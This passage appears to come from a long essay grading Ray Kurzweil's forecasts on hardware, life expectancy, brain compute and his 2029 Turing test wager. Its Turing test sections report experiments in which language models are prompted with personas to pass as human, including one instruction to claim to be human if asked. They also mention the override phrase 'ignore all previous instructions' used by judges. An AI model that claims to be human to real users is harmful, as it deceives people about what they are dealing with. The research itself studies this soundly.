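| The 2009 chapter | 1999 | 2009 | 2019 | 2019 |
| The 2019 chapter | 1999 | 2019 | 2029 | 2039 |
| A computer passes the Turing test | 1999 | 2029 | 2039 | 2059 |
| The singularity | 2005 | 2045 | 2055 | 2085 |

To be consistent, anyone who defends his record in either way should expect him to lose the wager. Supporters can't excuse the forecasts for 2009 and 2019 as ten years late and then treat the one for 2029 as reliable, unless they have a reason to think the Turing test is different. His better record on software might be one.

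Kurzweil's predictions don't all seem to be late by the same amount. Live translation came roughly ten years after the date he gave, while nanotube circuits still showed no sign of arriving in 2020. The COVID-19 pandemic made remote meetings normal one year after his date. His predictions for 2019 scored lower than those for 2009, which fits the idea that longer forecasts slip further but could also just reflect that the distant future is harder to predict.

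Armstrong suggested grading the 2019 chapter again in 2029 and 2039. He expected no consistent delay, only a mixture of predictions that were right, premature or wrong. He also pointed out that most of the predictions, such as those about the spread of a device, stay true once they become true. Kurzweil's score will therefore tend to rise as long as technology keeps improving, whether or not there is a consistent delay. A higher score in 2029 wouldn't show that he had been ten years early unless an unusually large share of the predictions came true close to that year.

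### The moving date for longer lives

Kurzweil's forecasts about life expectancy are off by far more than ten years. In his 1999 book, he wrote that life expectancy would be "over one hundred" by 2019. According to *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019*, the actual figure for the United States was 78.9 years, after three years of decline. Luu estimates that American life expectancy was rising by about 0.2 years per year when Kurzweil was writing. At that rate, going from 78.9 to 100 would take more than a century.

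In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would rise by more than a year every year. He later explained that he meant the years a person has left. If that number grows by more than a year annually, people move further from their expected death as they age.

Kurzweil started from too high a figure for the annual gain in life expectancy. Luu puts the gain at about 0.3 years per year worldwide, and much of that came from poorer countries reducing early deaths. These gains can't continue once most people reach old age, and they don't show that doctors are learning to slow ageing. Life expectancy among people who already lived long was rising by only about 0.1 years per year.

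Kurzweil expected the pace to change because medicine was becoming an information technology. His 2010 report describes the genome as the software of life, notes that the cost of reading it had halved every year since 1990, and concludes that the law of accelerating returns now applies to medicine too. Cheaper sequencing gives researchers more data about the body, but they still have to find treatments and test them on patients, which can take many years. Life expectancy is therefore a useful test of his claim that the law extends beyond computing, and the results so far count against it.

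Kurzweil has pushed back his date for the turning point over time. In 2001 he expected it by 2011. By 2016 he expected it by 2029, a shift of eighteen years in fifteen. He now expects it in the early 2030s. None of his dates has come true so far, but the latest shift is smaller, and the date is now getting closer.

Kurzweil's forecast for the Turing test has stayed at 2029 since 1999. A fixed date is a better test of his judgement than a moving one, because he can't be right merely by waiting. In 2016 he also expected the turning point in life expectancy by 2029, but he has since changed that forecast.

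## 2001 to 2026: how computing and AI research compared with the model

Kurzweil's forecasts about hardware are easier to check than those about medicine, because his 2001 essay gives a formula for hardware. The formula predicts that $1,000 will buy about 10^16 calculations per second (cps) in 2023 and about 10^17 at the start of 2026. Real chips are slower than predicted by a factor of about 25 to more than 1,000, depending on the chip and on what counts as a calculation. AI advanced quickly anyway, mostly because companies spent far more on computing and learned to train machines on text.

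### What 1,000 dollars buys

Most AI now runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips originally designed for graphics and games that do thousands of simple calculations at once. A GPU calculates faster when it uses fewer bits for each number, but the numbers are then less precise. A 32-bit number carries about seven significant digits, and an 8-bit number only one or two. Neural networks work well with rough numbers, so engineers usually choose lower precision. Recent GPUs also have special circuits for multiplying grids of numbers, which is most of the computation in a neural network.

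Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming GPU, cost about $1,600 in 2023. *Super-exponential versus exponential growth in compute price*, a LessWrong post defending Kurzweil's curve, lists it at 83 trillion operations per second. A reader pointed out that this figure is for ordinary 32-bit or 16-bit work. The card's specialized circuits reach 330 trillion at 16 bits and 661 trillion at 8 bits.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, puts the 2025 price of Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU, at $26,000. It also estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips at the end of 2025 bought about 1.4 trillion bit-operations per second. Epoch calculates this measure by multiplying a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each number, so that different chips can be compared fairly. At that rate, $1,000 bought the equivalent of about 1.8 × 10^14 8-bit operations per second.

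| Hardware | Precision | Operations per second for $1,000 | 2001 formula | Formula too high by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090, 2023 | 32-bit, ordinary circuits | 5.2 × 10^13 | 1.1 × 10^16 | 210 times |
| RTX 4090, 2023 | 16-bit, special circuits | 2.1 × 10^14 | 1.1 × 10^16 | 52 times |
| RTX 4090, 2023 | 8-bit, special circuits | 4.1 × 10^14 | 1.1 × 10^16 | 26 times |
| H100, 2025 | 16-bit, special circuits | 3.8 × 10^13 | 5.0 × 10^16 | 1,300 times |
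| H100, 2025 | 8-bit, special circuits | 7.6 × 10^13 | 5.0 × 10^16 | 660 times |
| Average AI chip, end of 2025 | 8-bit equivalent | 1.8 × 10^14 | 1.1 × 10^17 | 630 times |

The choice of precision changes the answer for the RTX 4090 by a factor of eight. The 8-bit figure is the fairest to Kurzweil, because his figures from 2000 onward assume the simpler calculations of neural networks. He expected these to be at least a hundred times cheaper than ordinary ones. On this card they are about eight times cheaper, so he was right that they would be cheaper but overestimated by how much.

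Other adjustments would change the result less. American consumer prices have risen by more than 80 per cent since 2001, and adjusting for this would nearly halve each shortfall. On the other hand, the prices here are for chips or cards, while those in Kurzweil's chart are for whole computers. The speeds are also theoretical maximums, which real programs rarely reach.

Hardware falls short of Kurzweil's curve by a factor of several hundred, which puts it eight or nine years behind schedule. His formula has price-performance reaching the level of the average late-2025 chip in 2017. Hardware is also falling further behind, because the formula now requires price-performance to double every ten and a half months.

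### Has the doubling time kept shrinking?

Epoch finds that since 2023 the average dollar has bought about 49 per cent more performance each year, a doubling every 1.7 years. The 90 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 2.3 years. Even a doubling every 1.4 years is much slower than the formula requires.

Earlier studies found somewhat slower growth. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance*, which covers 2006 to 2021, gives a doubling time for performance per dollar of 2.46 years for GPUs in general and 2.07 years for those used in machine learning. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found that speed doubled every 1.43 years at 16 bits and every 1.67 years at 32 bits. Because release prices also doubled about every five years, performance per dollar doubled more slowly, roughly every two years at 16 bits and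 every two and a half at 32 bits.

The drop from about two years to 1.7 is only weak evidence of acceleration, because the studies measure performance differently and Epoch's latest confidence interval includes the older figure for machine-learning GPUs. Growth was also uneven. Price-performance rose by only 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Data from the second period alone could suggest that growth had returned to Kurzweil's curve.

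Over a longer period, the doubling time seems to have grown. AI Impacts cites an estimate that computing improved tenfold every four years in the 1980s and 1990s, or doubled every 14 months. Kurzweil's formula gives the same rate for 2000 and increasingly faster rates after that. It predicts a gain of more than 500,000-fold from 2006 to 2025, whereas doubling every two years would give about 700-fold. Most of the shortfall in the table comes from these two decades.

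The LessWrong post argues that such studies are misleading because they cover a single paradigm, which should slow down before a new one takes over. This is a fair point about short periods. By the post's own forecast, computing would become about ten times cheaper between 2023 and 2030 on a steady exponential, and about a thousand times cheaper on Kurzweil's curve. That would mean a gain of about 2.5 times by the end of 2025 on the steady exponential and about 15 times on Kurzweil's curve. Epoch's figures show 2.5 times.

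The post also predicted that rising demand would push chip prices down, but so far the price of a leading chip has gone up. Epoch estimates that Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, after inflation, and delivers roughly 200 times the performance. Performance per dollar has still risen 37-fold, but the formula predicts a nearly 800-fold increase between 2016 and 2025.

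### The chart in the 2024 book

In *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil prints a new version of his chart, covering programmable computers from 1939 to 2023. He describes the trend as a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale, and in an interview with Science Friday he calls it a straight line. That would make it an ordinary exponential, not the double exponential he claimed in 2001. However, in STVP's *Ray Kurzweil's Optimistic Prognosis for Technology* (2024), the transcript of a Stanford event, a speaker still describes the line as "slightly upticking" and attributes the double exponential to Kurzweil.

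Kurzweil's own figures show that his 2001 curve fitted the past well but began to fail soon after he drew it. He told Science Friday that a dollar bought 0.000007 calculations per second in 1939 and 135 billion at the latest count. In the book he gives a gain of 11,200-fold since 2005. Together these figures imply a doubling about every 19 or 20 months from 1939 to 2005, almost exactly what the 2001 formula gives for the same years. After 2005 the formula predicts a doubling every 12 months, but Kurzweil reports one every 16.

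At 135 billion cps per dollar, $1,000 buys 1.35 × 10^14 cps, about 80 times less than the formula predicts for 2023. Next Big Idea Club's *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity* quotes a higher figure from Kurzweil, half a trillion cps per dollar, which is still well below the old curve. He gives the total gain since 1939 as 75 quadrillion-fold alongside both figures, but only the higher one is consistent with that gain.

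The chart plots the best machine of each period, not necessarily what a typical buyer gets. *Moore's Law over 125 Years* (2023), an investor's blog post that updates the chart, acknowledges "thousands of invisible dots" below the leaders. According to *Will our children become cyborgs?* (2024), a blog review of Kurzweil's book, the last two points are TPUs, Google's specialised AI chips. Google leased these chips, so someone had to estimate a purchase price. The reviewer drew a trend line from the second point to the next-to-last and got a doubling every 18.4 months.

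A large error is also easy to miss on a chart that spans so many powers of ten. The LessWrong post describes a $270 AMD graphics card from 2023 as on trend, but the card falls short of the 2001 formula by a factor of about 135.

### Moore's law and the sixth paradigm

Manufacturers continued to shrink transistors after 2019, Kurzweil's date for the end of Moore's law, and in 2024 he described the physical limits as still ahead. He was right that progress would get harder. Del Sozzo and colleagues contrast GPUs with the ordinary processors of the late twentieth century and find that recent gains have generally required more electricity and higher prices. GPUs also approached the maximum size that chip-making equipment can print, and in 2024 Nvidia began joining separate pieces of silicon to get around this limit.

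Kurzweil's favoured successor, circuits made of carbon nanotubes, has not reached the market for AI chips. His broader forecast of three-dimensional circuits has been more accurate. Manufacturers stack memory chips, and Nvidia has used stacked memory in its data-centre GPUs since 2016, but the circuits that do the calculating are still mostly flat.

Instead, chip designers kept using silicon but made their chips more specialised. An ordinary GPU core can multiply two numbers and add a third in one clock cycle. In 2017 Nvidia introduced "tensor cores", which do 64 of these operations in one cycle to multiply two four-by-four grids of numbers and add a third grid. *Moore's Law over 125 Years* treats the moves from general processors to GPUs and then to neural-network chips as changes of the kind Kurzweil described. On his own list, though, all these chips belong to the fifth paradigm, integrated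 circuits.

Gains from specialisation may not last as long as those from miniaturisation did. Going from 32-bit to 4-bit numbers takes three halvings, and only two more are possible before each number is a single bit. "Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive, describes faster growth partly because it compares 16-bit calculations on older chips with 4-bit ones on newer chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that this comparison nearly doubles the apparent rate of progress, and they think it implausible that such gains could continue.

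Kurzweil was more accurate about how computers would be organised. In his 2001 Edge talk, he said that within fifteen or twenty years computers would be massively parallel and run on biologically inspired models. GPUs running neural networks fit this description well and became standard in AI within that period. He was wrong to expect that people would devise the models largely by understanding the brain.

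He also came close with supercomputers. He predicted a brain-level supercomputer by 2010, and IBM planned to start a machine with that speed in 2012. This two-year delay is much shorter than the delay for a $1,000 computer, because a government can spend more on a supercomputer when prices fall more slowly than predicted.

Kurzweil's forecast of brain-scanning nanobots by 2030 has more than three years left, but current scanning technology is far from what they would require. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a LessWrong post, describes a dataset covering one cubic millimetre of human cortex, about a millionth of a brain. Scanning a whole brain in the same detail would take far more microscopes than exist, and 1,500 to 4,000 workers at the project's peak. The method uses chemically prepared dead tissue, so even a complete scan wouldn't produce the nanobots Kurzweil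 predicted.

### Spending and better software

Price-performance improved more slowly than Kurzweil expected, but the computing available for AI grew much faster than his curve, mainly because buyers spent more. Epoch estimates that quarterly spending on the AI chips it tracks rose 16-fold after inflation, from about $3.8 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to about $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025. Each dollar bought 2.5 times the performance by the end of that period, so the total computing power sold per quarter rose about 40-fold.

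The rates in the table measure different things, so they can't simply be multiplied together.

| Quantity | Growth | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Performance per dollar of AI chips, 2023 to 2025 | about 1.5 times a year | 90 per cent interval of 1.36 to 1.66 |
| Spending on AI chips, 2023 to 2025 | about 2.7 times a year | estimated sales and prices, incomplete coverage |
| Computing that large AI models demand | 2.3 to 4 times a year | estimates of the doubling time range from 6 to 10 months |
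| AI performance per dollar at a fixed benchmark score | 5 to 10 times a year | combines better software, cheaper hardware and lower profit margins |

The figures for computing demand come from earlier studies that Del Sozzo and colleagues cite. At those rates, demand doubles 12 to 20 times in a decade. Cheaper chips would supply about six of these doublings at Epoch's current rate. The other six to 14 would have to come from larger budgets, longer training and better use of the hardware.

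Software also improved quickly. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of about five to ten each year. At Epoch's rate, hardware accounts for a factor of only about 1.5, leaving a factor of roughly three to seven for everything else. Competition between companies explains some of the remainder, and better algorithms and smaller models probably explain much of the rest. These figures are for the price of using a model, and training could have become cheaper at a different rate. Gundlach and colleagues also note that many advances on difficult benchmarks came from more expensive models.

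Kurzweil's model includes spending, but it can't explain these figures. In the model, growth speeds up in proportion to spending, so a 16-fold increase in spending should have cut the doubling time from 20 months to a little over one month. The doubling time hasn't fallen by anything close to that much, although some of the effect may come later because chip design takes years, and AI chips are only part of all computing.

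Spending can't keep growing at this pace for long. Starting from 60 billion dollars a quarter, it would exceed 13 trillion dollars a year by the end of 2029, more than a tenth of today's world output. When that growth slows, the growth of computing power will depend much more on price-performance, as Kurzweil assumed it did.

Kurzweil's case is stronger over several decades. In the 2024 book, he recalls visiting the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt in 1964 to see the Perceptron, a single-layer neural network that could recognise printed letters but failed when their size or font changed. Rosenblatt told him that more layers would solve the problem, but died before he could test the idea. Networks with many layers became widespread only in the 2010s, when computing had become cheap enough to train them. Kurzweil estimates that the price-performance of computing improved 2.8 billion-fold between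 1969 and 2016. No company could have matched that gain by spending more. Cheap computing was therefore necessary for modern AI, even though larger budgets drove most of the recent growth.

### Reading instead of scanning

In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil predicted that computers would be able to read and understand documents on their own by the second decade of the century, and that people could then have them read all the world's literature. Large language models trained on much of the public web appeared around 2019 and 2020, so his date was about right.

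Kurzweil also understood that what one machine learns can be copied to others. His team had spent years teaching one computer to recognise speech, but anyone could then copy the result in seconds. Companies now do this on a huge scale, training a model once and running many copies of it.

Kurzweil was only partly right about the method, though. He listed several routes to intelligent software and called copying the brain "the most compelling scenario". He also thought progress would come from more detailed models of neurons, while language models use very simplified ones. He expected engineers to build a machine that could understand language and then give it a library. Engineers instead trained a network on the library to predict the next piece of text, and it learned to use language from that training.

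How machines reach human level also matters for the law of accelerating returns. If they do so by 2029 through training on text, they will have done it without the scanners and brain models on which Kurzweil based his timetable.

### How much computing a brain needs

According to *Will our children become cyborgs?*, Kurzweil lowered his estimate of the brain's computing power to 10^14 cps in his 2024 book. He had used 10^16 in 2005 and 2 × 10^16 in 2001. He argues that if 10^14 is too low, enough computing power for a more detailed simulation will soon be available.

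There are good reasons to estimate the brain's computing speed lower than Kurzweil did. In 2001 he assumed that each connection in the brain makes 200 calculations per second. A reader of the LessWrong post on computing prices argued that the useful rate is probably below 10. Using 10 in Kurzweil's multiplication gives 10^15 calculations per second for the whole brain.

An independent study by Joseph Carlsmith for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, reached a similar number. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods. One estimates the computing needed to model the brain's mechanisms, and another scales up from a part of the brain that machines can already imitate. He concluded that 10^15 operations per second is more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, but he did not rule out much higher figures. His figure is ten times Kurzweil's new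 estimate and a tenth of Kurzweil's 2005 estimate.

The next table shows when $1,000 spent on average AI chips would match each estimate at 8-bit precision. The later dates come from extending Epoch's trend from the end of 2025, and the range comes from the trend's confidence interval.

| Brain estimate, cps | 2001 formula | At Epoch's measured trend |
|---|---|---|
| 10^14 (Kurzweil, 2024) | 2016 | about 2024 |
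| 10^15 (Open Philanthropy) | 2019 | 2030 (2029 to 2031) |
| 10^16 (Kurzweil, 2005) | 2022 | 2035 (2034 to 2039) |
| 2 × 10^16 (Kurzweil, 2001) | 2023 | 2037 (2035 to 2041) |

The lowest estimate puts the date close to 2020 or 2023, the years Kurzweil gave for a $1,000 computer to match a brain. An RTX 4090 already exceeded 10^14 in 2023. But the formula was still wrong, because it would have put the same milestone in 2016. Kurzweil overestimated both how much computing it takes to match a brain and how fast computing would grow, and the two errors roughly cancel out.

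IBM's Blue Gene supercomputer passed the lower estimate, 10^14 operations per second, in 2005. If a brain needs no more than that, the largest laboratories had enough computing power to run a human-level program by then, but nobody knew how to write one. In that case, we could infer very little from the hardware date about when the software will arrive.

Calculations per second may not be the right measure. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* argues that large computers are increasingly limited by how fast they can move information between their parts, and that communication probably uses a large share of the brain's resources too. By this standard, hardware has improved more slowly. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the rate at which Nvidia's data-centre GPUs can exchange data with their main memory doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years.

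Kurzweil's 2045 calculation requires machines with a billion times the capacity of all human brains, and current trends fall short of that on either of his estimates of the brain's capacity. If Epoch's trend continues, a trillion dollars in 2045 will buy about 400 times the capacity of all human brains at 10^14 cps per brain, or about four times at 10^16. A doubling every 16 months, the rate in Kurzweil's latest book, would raise the first figure to about 3,400, still some 300,000 times too low.

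## 2023 to 2026: language models in Turing tests and the state of the wager

Kurzweil's forecast for 2029 depends on how well machines converse, not on how much computing the world builds. Since 2023, language models have often passed for people in short conversations. In a 2025 experiment, judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human over a real person 73 per cent of the time. That experiment was much easier for a machine than the test Kurzweil and Kapor agreed on, which nobody appears to have run yet.

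### One partner at a time

The best-known experiments are by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists who began them at the University of California San Diego. For *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), they ran a simplified test on a public website. A judge chatted with one partner for up to five minutes and then decided whether it was a person or a machine.

Each language model had a prompt, a set of written instructions on how to behave. GPT-4 passed for human in 6 to 50 per cent of games, depending on the prompt. The most successful instructions were to act like a sassy young person who misspelled words, was bad at maths and wasn't really trying to convince anyone. Judges identified real people as human in 66 per cent of games. They mistook ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, for a human in 22 per cent, more often than any version of GPT-3.5.

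Jones and Bergen had tried dozens of combinations of model and prompt, so the best score could have been partly luck. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), they checked the result in a controlled experiment with 500 new participants, who each played once. With nearly the same prompt, GPT-4 was judged human 54 per cent of the time. The figure for ELIZA was again 22 per cent, and for real people it was 67 per cent.

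Despite the paper's title, these judges could tell GPT-4 from a person to some extent. They mistook GPT-4 for a human 54 per cent of the time, but they judged real people to be human more often. If half their partners had been GPT-4 and half people, they would have been right about 57 per cent of the time.

### A person and a machine side by side

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026), who released their first results in 2025, used Turing's harder arrangement. A judge chatted with a person and a machine in side-by-side windows and had up to five minutes to decide which was the person. The participants were 126 undergraduates and 158 workers recruited online. Each played four rounds as a judge and four as the human competitor, which produced 1,023 games. A typical conversation had only eight messages.

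Some models had a "persona" prompt telling them to act like an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. Others were given only some background, such as recent news, and told to convince the judge in a Turing test. The table shows how often judges chose the machine, including in a later experiment with a longer time limit.

| Machine | Undergraduates, 5 minutes | Online workers, 5 minutes | Online workers, 15 minutes |
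|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | not tested |
| GPT-5, persona | not tested | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, no persona | 26% | 47% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% | 42% | not tested |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% | 25% | not tested |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

The widely reported 73 per cent is GPT-4.5's win rate across both five-minute groups. Without the persona, it won only 36 per cent of its games.

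The judge has to choose which of the two is human, so the person's and the machine's win rates add up to 100 per cent, and GPT-4.5's human opponents won only 27 per cent of the time. Random guessing would have picked out the person in half the games, so these judges did worse than chance.

A perfect imitator would win about half its games. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) treats any higher rate as a sign that the researchers did something wrong. This makes some sense, because judges who take the machine for the human 73 per cent of the time are noticing a real difference and misinterpreting it, since they would have been right 73 per cent of the time had they reversed every verdict.

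Jones and Bergen answer that people also differ in how human they seem, so if two people competed, the one who better matched the judge's idea of a person would win more often. They suggest that the human competitors might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they had also been told to play an introverted 19-year-old. This dispute does not affect the wager, because its rules allow a machine to rank above the human foils.

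### Longer and stricter tests

Five minutes is very short, especially for a judge holding two conversations at once. Jones and Bergen therefore repeated the experiment with a 15-minute limit and 205 new online workers. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5. It won 59 per cent of its games, which was better than chance but only just statistically significant.

The extra time may have helped the judges a little. Among online workers, LLaMa's win rate fell from 65 to 56 per cent and ELIZA's from 27 to 17, although chance could explain both drops. Judges still couldn't reliably tell LLaMa from a person.

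In *The Imitation Game According To Turing* (2025), Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues followed Turing's paper more closely and got the opposite result. They set no time limit, and judges correctly identified GPT-4-Turbo in 36 of 37 games. They also ran games in which a man imitated a woman, as in Turing's original parlour game. If those games set the standard, the machine has to deceive judges as often as the man does, which need not be 50 per cent of the time.

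The two results are compatible. GPT-4-Turbo is older than GPT-4.5, and Jones and Bergen's judges correctly identified the human in 79 per cent of games against GPT-4o without a persona. The experiments used different models and designs, so we can't tell how much the unlimited time helped the judges.

A newer model, ChatGPT 5.2, did well in a test in Finland that had no time limit. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, had expected it to fail in Finnish, because models have less Finnish text to learn from and everyday Finnish differs greatly from the formal language. Each judge sent the same questions to a person and to the model, then decided which was human. The final verdicts were 17 right, 16 wrong and 3 undecided, about what guessing would produce. The researchers had asked the model to write its own prompt, so its success didn't depend on a persona they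 had designed.

The Finnish games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, but judges asked only about five questions on average, and they were answering another judge's questions at the same time. The software matched the length of the model's answers to the person's, which removed one possible clue. With only 36 judges, the result is also imprecise, and is consistent with judges being right two thirds of the time in a larger experiment.

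None of these experiments recruited AI experts as judges. The Loebner Prize, an annual contest that did use expert judges, ran from 1990 to 2020 without declaring that any program had passed, but it ended before models like GPT-4 existed.

### What the judges asked

Judges made small talk in 61 per cent of the five-minute three-party games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half of them. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent of games, although Turing's example questions included chess and arithmetic.

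Judges often based their verdicts on writing style, which could mislead them. In 23 verdicts on individual answers, judges in Finland cited colloquial language as evidence of a human. Two of those verdicts were right, 15 were wrong and six were undecided. The judges expected a chatbot to write formal Finnish, but the model had learned to write the way people speak.

Jones and Bergen's judges were most accurate when they used one of two less common approaches, typing something bizarre or trying a known trick for making a chatbot misbehave, such as telling it to ignore all previous instructions. The judges who did this may simply have been more skilful, so the approaches themselves may not have helped.

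The experiments give mixed evidence on Kapor's prediction that questions about bodily and emotional life would expose a machine. In the 2024 experiment, judges who asked about human experiences were right 75 per cent of the time. In the later side-by-side games, such questions were among the least effective. Jones and Bergen point out that models train on many descriptions of experiences such as being in love or feeling the wind on one's face. Kapor had argued that people leave much of their experience out of what they write, but they seem to have written down enough for a machine to answer a few questions convincingly.

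Judges who share a particular experience may be better at identifying the machine. Segersven and Henttonen cite an earlier test with rock climbers, in which a language model was fluent in climbing slang and facts but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. Climbers know what a good answer to such questions sounds like, so they may reject one that a non-climber would find plausible.

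The benefit of general knowledge about AI is less clear. In 2023 Jones and Bergen found that judges did better if they knew more about language models or had played more games. They found no benefit from such knowledge in 2024, and no consistent benefit in the side-by-side games. Practice could matter for the wager if the same judges serve in all three trials of a session.

A machine's text can also contain clues that people fail to use. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) showed more than 3,800 participants pairs of answers to questions about short stories, one by a person and one by a GPT model. Participants found GPT-5's answers harder to recognise than GPT-4's. But a simple statistical model using features such as length, typing errors and punctuation separated GPT-5's answers from people's with 92.5 per cent accuracy, and GPT-5 itself judged much more accurately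 than the participants did.

Zhao and colleagues tested prepared answers, so a machine with a persona might leave fewer clues in live conversation. Still, their results show that fooling people doesn't prove a machine writes like a person. The wager bans computer help, so its judges couldn't use detection software, but they could learn beforehand which clues to look for.

### Intelligence or casual talk?

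The argument for treating the test as a measure of intelligence is that if a judge who can ask about anything can't tell the machine from the person, it is hard to explain why only the person should count as intelligent. Segersven and Henttonen add that critics who dismiss a pass as surface mimicry underestimate how much someone must know to talk like a member of a community. In sociologists' versions of the test, human outsiders often fail to pass as members, even when they have lived among the people they are imitating.

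The results with and without a persona are strong evidence against that view, at least for the five-minute test. The persona doubled GPT-4.5's win rate without any change to the model. Without a persona, GPT-4o did about as well as ELIZA, although GPT-4o can write programs and explain physics and ELIZA can't. Neither result would make much sense if the test mainly measured intelligence. Some judges judged ELIZA to be human because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI.

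Jones and Bergen think the persona can't be dismissed as a mere trick, since in each game the machine must seem more human than a real person who is also trying to convince the judge. They interpret the test as a measure of humanlikeness, which people once expected to require intelligence above all. Computers have since become so good at chess and arithmetic that judges now look for other signs of humanity. One of the better reasons for judging a candidate human was that it didn't know something.

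The evidence best fits the view that a five-minute pass shows a machine can imitate casual talk between strangers, an impressive but fairly narrow ability. Kurzweil claimed that only human-level intelligence can pass a properly designed test, where a competent judge has time to pursue difficult subjects, so these experiments neither confirm nor refute his claim.

### How the experiment compares with the wager

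The next table compares the five-minute experiment with the wager's rules, which KurzweilAI reissued in 2020.

| | Five-minute experiment | The wager |
|---|---|---|
| Length | up to 5 minutes for two chats at once | 2 hours with each of four candidates |
| Judges | undergraduates and paid online workers | three people chosen by a committee |
| Human foils | one per game, from the same group as the judge | three per trial, unknown to the judges |
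| Verdict | choose which of two is human | label each candidate human or machine, then rank all four |
| Pass condition | a win rate not significantly below 50% over many games | two of three judges say "human", and the machine's median rank equals or beats those of two foils |
| Repetition | 1,023 games in all | at least three trials per session |
| Safeguards | ELIZA as a check on the judges, predictions registered in advance, delayed replies from the machine | detailed rules against cheating, written and verified by the committee |

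The wager combines the two kinds of test that Jones and Bergen used. Labelling each candidate resembles their one-partner games, and ranking the candidates resembles their side-by-side games. If each judge independently had a 54 per cent chance of taking the machine for human, as in the 2024 experiment, the machine would fool at least two of three judges in 56 per cent of trials. A real person with a 67 per cent chance of being judged human would convince at least two judges in 75 per cent of trials. The machine would still have to meet the ranking condition.

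The biggest untested difference is interview length. In the 15-minute games, a typical conversation had 22 messages. At the same pace, a two-hour interview would have about 176, and the judge could give each candidate full attention. The machine would have to keep an invented life consistent throughout. The judge could return to a vague answer an hour later, or spend twenty minutes teaching the candidate a new game to see how well it learned.

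The persona might also work less well in a longer test. A bored teenager who gives short answers is believable in a five-minute chat, but over two hours would seem odd beside three foils told to respond as humanly as possible. Kurzweil objected that Eugene Goostman's persona excused mistakes, and that objection applies here too. The committee writes the instructions for the computer as well as the foils, so it could try to rule out an evasive persona.

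Nobody has tested a language model against judges selected for their skill. Jones and Bergen list expert judges, rewards for correct verdicts and conversations of an hour or more as subjects for future research. The undergraduates in their experiment were harder to fool than the online workers, perhaps because they could ask fellow students about campus life. A committee that wanted a demanding test could choose judges and foils with a shared background, but that alone may not be enough, since most of the undergraduates still chose GPT-4.5 as the human.

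### Where the wager stands

By early October 2026 the Long Now Foundation had announced no result, and there was no public sign that anyone had called a session. Kurzweil kept the 2029 date in his 2024 book, published more than a year after GPT-4 appeared, so he evidently didn't think GPT-4 had won him the bet. Neither he nor Kapor appears to have treated the later experiments as settling it.

Forecasts of Kurzweil's chance of winning vary. On 19 September 2025, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020), a question on the forecast-aggregation site Metaculus, put it at 85 per cent, with 524 forecasters taking part. *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, a play-money market on Manifold, had put it at 60 per cent on 13 July. By 24 November, two related Manifold markets stood at 52 and 55 per cent, according to the page for a third, *Which AI model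 will first pass the Longbets version*.

Different resolution rules could explain part of the gap. The 60 per cent market pays out for Kurzweil only if the Long Now Foundation announces that he has won, so traders must also consider whether the session will happen and whether somebody will enter a suitable machine. In September 2025, forecasters on another Metaculus question gave April 2029 as their median date for an AI to pass a "long, informed, adversarial" Turing test, which implies only slightly better than even odds by the end of 2029. That is close to Manifold's prices and suggests that 85 per cent may be too high, unless the wager's test is considerably easier.

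In a later Manifold market, *AGI When?*, traders bet on when an AI will be able to pass a high-quality adversarial Turing test. Its expected year on 9 May 2026 was 2046, which looks much more pessimistic. But the expected year is an average, and bets on very late dates can pull it far beyond the median, so we can't use it to infer the chance of a pass by 2029.

### Who would build the machine?

Companies train their chatbots to say that they are machines. Jones and Bergen point out that a language model without a prompt would fail a Turing test by admitting this. A prompt can easily prevent the admission. The one ChatGPT wrote for the Finnish experiment included an instruction to say it was human if asked. Kurzweil could therefore call a session and enter an existing model with a good prompt, without needing a company to build one.

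Passing a two-hour test might require special training, however, and companies have little commercial reason to provide it. Spelling mistakes, slow replies and feigned ignorance help a machine pass for human but make it a worse assistant. Companies might also not want to advertise how well their products deceive people. Jones and Bergen warn that machines that pass for human, or "counterfeit people", could spread misinformation or replace real relationships.

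Someone outside the large companies could prepare a machine for the wager instead. Anyone can download and further train LLaMa, which already matched people in the 15-minute games. A downloaded model is also safer to rely on than one a company can withdraw, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5. But the wager's rules don't require anyone to prepare a machine for the final session in 2029. If nobody does, Kapor could win even though engineers know how to build a machine that would pass.

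## By 2026: why the dates gained credibility, and how far

People now usually take Kurzweil's 2029 forecast to mean artificial general intelligence (AGI), or human-level AI. By 2026 this forecast was common among people who follow AI closely, although two large surveys of experts still put the most likely period around 2050. His 2045 date for the singularity has gained much less support because it depends on connecting computers to people's brains.

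### Surveys and forecasting sites

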